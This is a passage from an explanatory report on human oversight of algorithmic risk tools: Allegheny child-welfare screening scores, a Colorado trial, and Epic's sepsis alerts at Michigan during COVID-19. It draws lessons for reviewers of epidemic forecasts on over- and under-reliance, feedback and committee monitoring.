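Workers were better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest. When the recalculated score justified the mandatory label, they were about equally likely to investigate regardless of what the screen showed, even if the displayed placement score was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, the researchers found that workers clearly corrected for the error only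 in the highest band.

The investigations suggest that these were good decisions. In the same 11 to 15 band, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. However, this comparison covers only the families that workers chose to investigate.

Workers could correct the scores because they had other information. They had heard the caller's allegation, which the tool did not use, and could open the county's records to see the family's actual history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, since they would never have worked without a score.

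The tool's scores did influence workers, who departed from them more often when the scores were wrong. For cases that deserved the mandatory label by the recalculated score, the chance of investigation rose from 58% before the tool arrived to 71% afterwards, while the overall rate stayed at about 45%.

A worker who finds three earlier reports in a family's file will investigate despite a low score, and can do so without noticing that the score is faulty. The tool displayed none of its inputs, and the researchers think workers might have discovered the false zeros if it had. They also think workers might have trusted the displayed inputs and stopped opening the records. A monthly count of overrides at each score might have exposed the fault without that risk, because it would have shown surprisingly many investigations of low-scoring families.

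In a newer trial, Grimon and Mills (*Better Together?*, 2025) tested whether such scores help children when they are calculated correctly. The trial covered 4,681 children reported to the authorities in a Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers decided which reports to investigate, and for randomly selected families they could consult a score much like Allegheny's. Children in those families had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

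The teams investigated no more of the high-scoring children than before, so they did not achieve this by obeying the score. Nearly everything in the score came from records they could already look up, but notes from their meetings suggest that having the family's history summarised let them focus more on the current allegation and on what had changed at home. This benefit would not have shown up in a count of how often people agreed with the machine. The evidence comes from one county, though, and the main combined measure of harm only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046).

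### The sepsis alerts of April 2020

The University of Michigan's hospital used a sepsis model made by Epic, which supplies electronic patient records. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* explains that the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, meant as the percentage chance of developing sepsis within six hours. The hospital set the alert threshold at 6. A patient who scores 6 should have a 94% chance of not developing sepsis in that time, so staff had to expect many false alarms even if the model worked as intended.

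Then patients with COVID-19 arrived with fevers but without the bacterial infections that usually cause sepsis. The model was relying on a sign whose meaning had changed, another case of dataset shift. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, a letter by Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), reports that the hospital's committee for clinical AI, whose chair co-wrote the letter, shut the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts.

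Nurses were the first to report too many sepsis alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, later counted the alerts at Michigan and three other health systems to check the nurses' reports.

| Week, counted from the first COVID-19 case | Patients in the 24 hospitals | Alerts per day | Alerts as a share of patients |
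|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 4 weeks after | 6,475 | 1,478 | 23% |

Three weeks after the first case, the hospitals had 35% fewer patients than three weeks before it, but 43% more alerts. Cancelled operations explain some of the rise in daily alerts as a share of patients, since relatively healthy patients had left. If those patients had never set off an alert, the earlier total of 953 daily alerts would have come from 6,634 patients, a share of 14%. The actual share was 21%, so the patients in the hospitals were also setting off more alerts than before.

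One week after the first case, the number of alerts was slightly lower than before, but the share of patients who triggered them had already begun to rise. A committee that watched only the number of alerts would have seen nothing unusual. At Michigan, nurses noticed the volume of alerts, and the committee does not appear to have found the problem on a chart. The committee had the authority to act for the whole hospital.

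A clinician judging one alert would have had little chance of identifying the cause. A sepsis warning for a feverish patient is unremarkable, and a nurse who dismisses it may think no more about it. The pattern was visible only across many alerts. Michigan's nurses handled individual alerts, while the committee oversaw the system as a whole.

Nobody measured whether the alerts had become less accurate. Wong and colleagues point out that more than a quarter of the patients hospitalised in the first wave went to intensive care or died, so many of the alerts may have been for very ill patients. Even so, the hospital's usual response to a sepsis alert was designed for bacterial infection and might have been wrong for them. The committee therefore had good reason to pause the alerts, but it based its diagnosis of dataset shift on clinical judgement.

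Pausing the alerts could have delayed treatment for a patient who did have bacterial sepsis. Later evaluations of the model suggest this risk was modest. *From Algorithm to Bedside* cites a test at a large academic centre in which the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis and raised alerts in 18% of all hospital stays.

University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the tool was no more accurate than a coin toss when it used only data from before a patient had received tests or treatment for sepsis. It had apparently been picking up doctors' suspicions from the tests they ordered. A doctor who suspects sepsis, orders a blood culture and then sees an alert learns very little, because the alert partly repeats the doctor's own judgement.

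### Ignoring a machine that is usually wrong

Clinicians have continued to ignore many sepsis alerts. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* summarises interviews with 21 hospital leaders at 15 American medical centres, who reported more distrust and confusion about machine-learning models than about fixed-rule alerts.

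These figures show low use, which is not always under-reliance, since a nurse is right to dismiss a false alert. False alerts are also common in newer work. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 study of almost 32,000 hospital stays, found that a sepsis model caught 62% of cases at the chosen threshold and raised six false alerts for every true one. To establish under-reliance, a hospital would have to count the true alerts that staff dismissed when responding would have improved the patient's care.

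Low use is avoidable too. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts Epic's model with a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a trial at several sites, the Johns Hopkins system was associated with fewer deaths and more timely antibiotics. The two systems differ in their training data, what they predict and how closely staff were involved, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered most.

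### What carries over to forecasts

The original three cases differed in what staff could learn, how soon they could learn the truth and what it cost them to disagree.

| | Information the model lacked | When the truth could emerge | Cost of disagreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Answers to further questions | When the crew reached the patient | None; agreeing could send two extra vehicles |
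| Allegheny | The caller's allegation and the correct records | After an investigation, or possibly never | A supervisor's approval at the highest scores |
| Michigan | The new disease, and complaints from other wards | As test results arrived and the illness developed | Unclear for one alert; a committee decision to stop them all |

Copenhagen and Allegheny show that the effort of agreeing with a machine also matters. Copenhagen's dispatchers could freely ignore an alert, while Allegheny's workers needed permission to depart from the highest scores and still did so in a third of cases. Reviewers of a flood forecast face similar pressures if raising it means waking a mayor and leaving it alone means no extra work. An agency that wants honest corrections should try to make changing a forecast about as easy as accepting it.

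A county epidemiologist who can call the hospital also has separate access to the source data, much like an Allegheny worker who can open a family's file, although no records exist yet for next month's admissions.

Michigan's later finding has a close parallel in epidemic surveillance. Case counts depend partly on how many patients doctors test, as Australia's influenza forecasters learned in 2017. If a forecast alarms doctors into testing more, the next count may rise and seem to confirm the forecast. A reviewer should treat that rise as weaker evidence for the forecast than, say, a rise in intensive-care patients.

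Feedback works differently for forecasts. A hotline worker who wrongly closes a case may never hear of the family again, and Blomberg and colleagues describe no routine for telling dispatchers which of their calls turned out to be cardiac arrests. An epidemic forecast can be compared with what happened whether or not the reviewer changed it, but this takes weeks and the result may be ambiguous, as it was after California's stay-at-home order. There are also far fewer events to learn from. The Copenhagen trial analysed 654 separate emergencies, while a health department gets one influenza season a year.

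It is also uncertain whether forecast reviewers will rely on the machine too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that researchers have found automation bias mostly in diagnosis, where the answer already exists, and rejection of machine advice mostly in predictions of the future. That pattern suggests that under-reliance is the greater risk for forecast reviewers. But recognising a cardiac arrest is a diagnosis, and Copenhagen's dispatchers did not follow the alerts blindly, so the type of task is at best a rough guide to which error to expect.

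Finlayson and colleagues recommend a division of work that would suit a forecasting agency. Front-line staff report outputs that no longer make sense, and a committee monitors accuracy, watches for changes in the data and tells staff what became of their reports. The committee can also run a model silently in a new setting before anyone acts on its scores. Spangler and colleagues had a committee track how well the software's scores matched patients' vital signs, and they retrained the model early in the trial when its performance seemed to be declining.

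Forecasters could watch for warning signs in the same way, for example by tracking the share of counties where a model predicts a sharp rise. If the share jumps from 10% to 60% in a week, the model may have received bad data, or a real epidemic may have begun. Michigan's committee faced the same ambiguity, because the extra alerts came from patients who really were ill. The committee could stop the alerts while nurses kept checking patients at the bedside, but a health department that withdraws a forecast needs another way to anticipate outbreaks.
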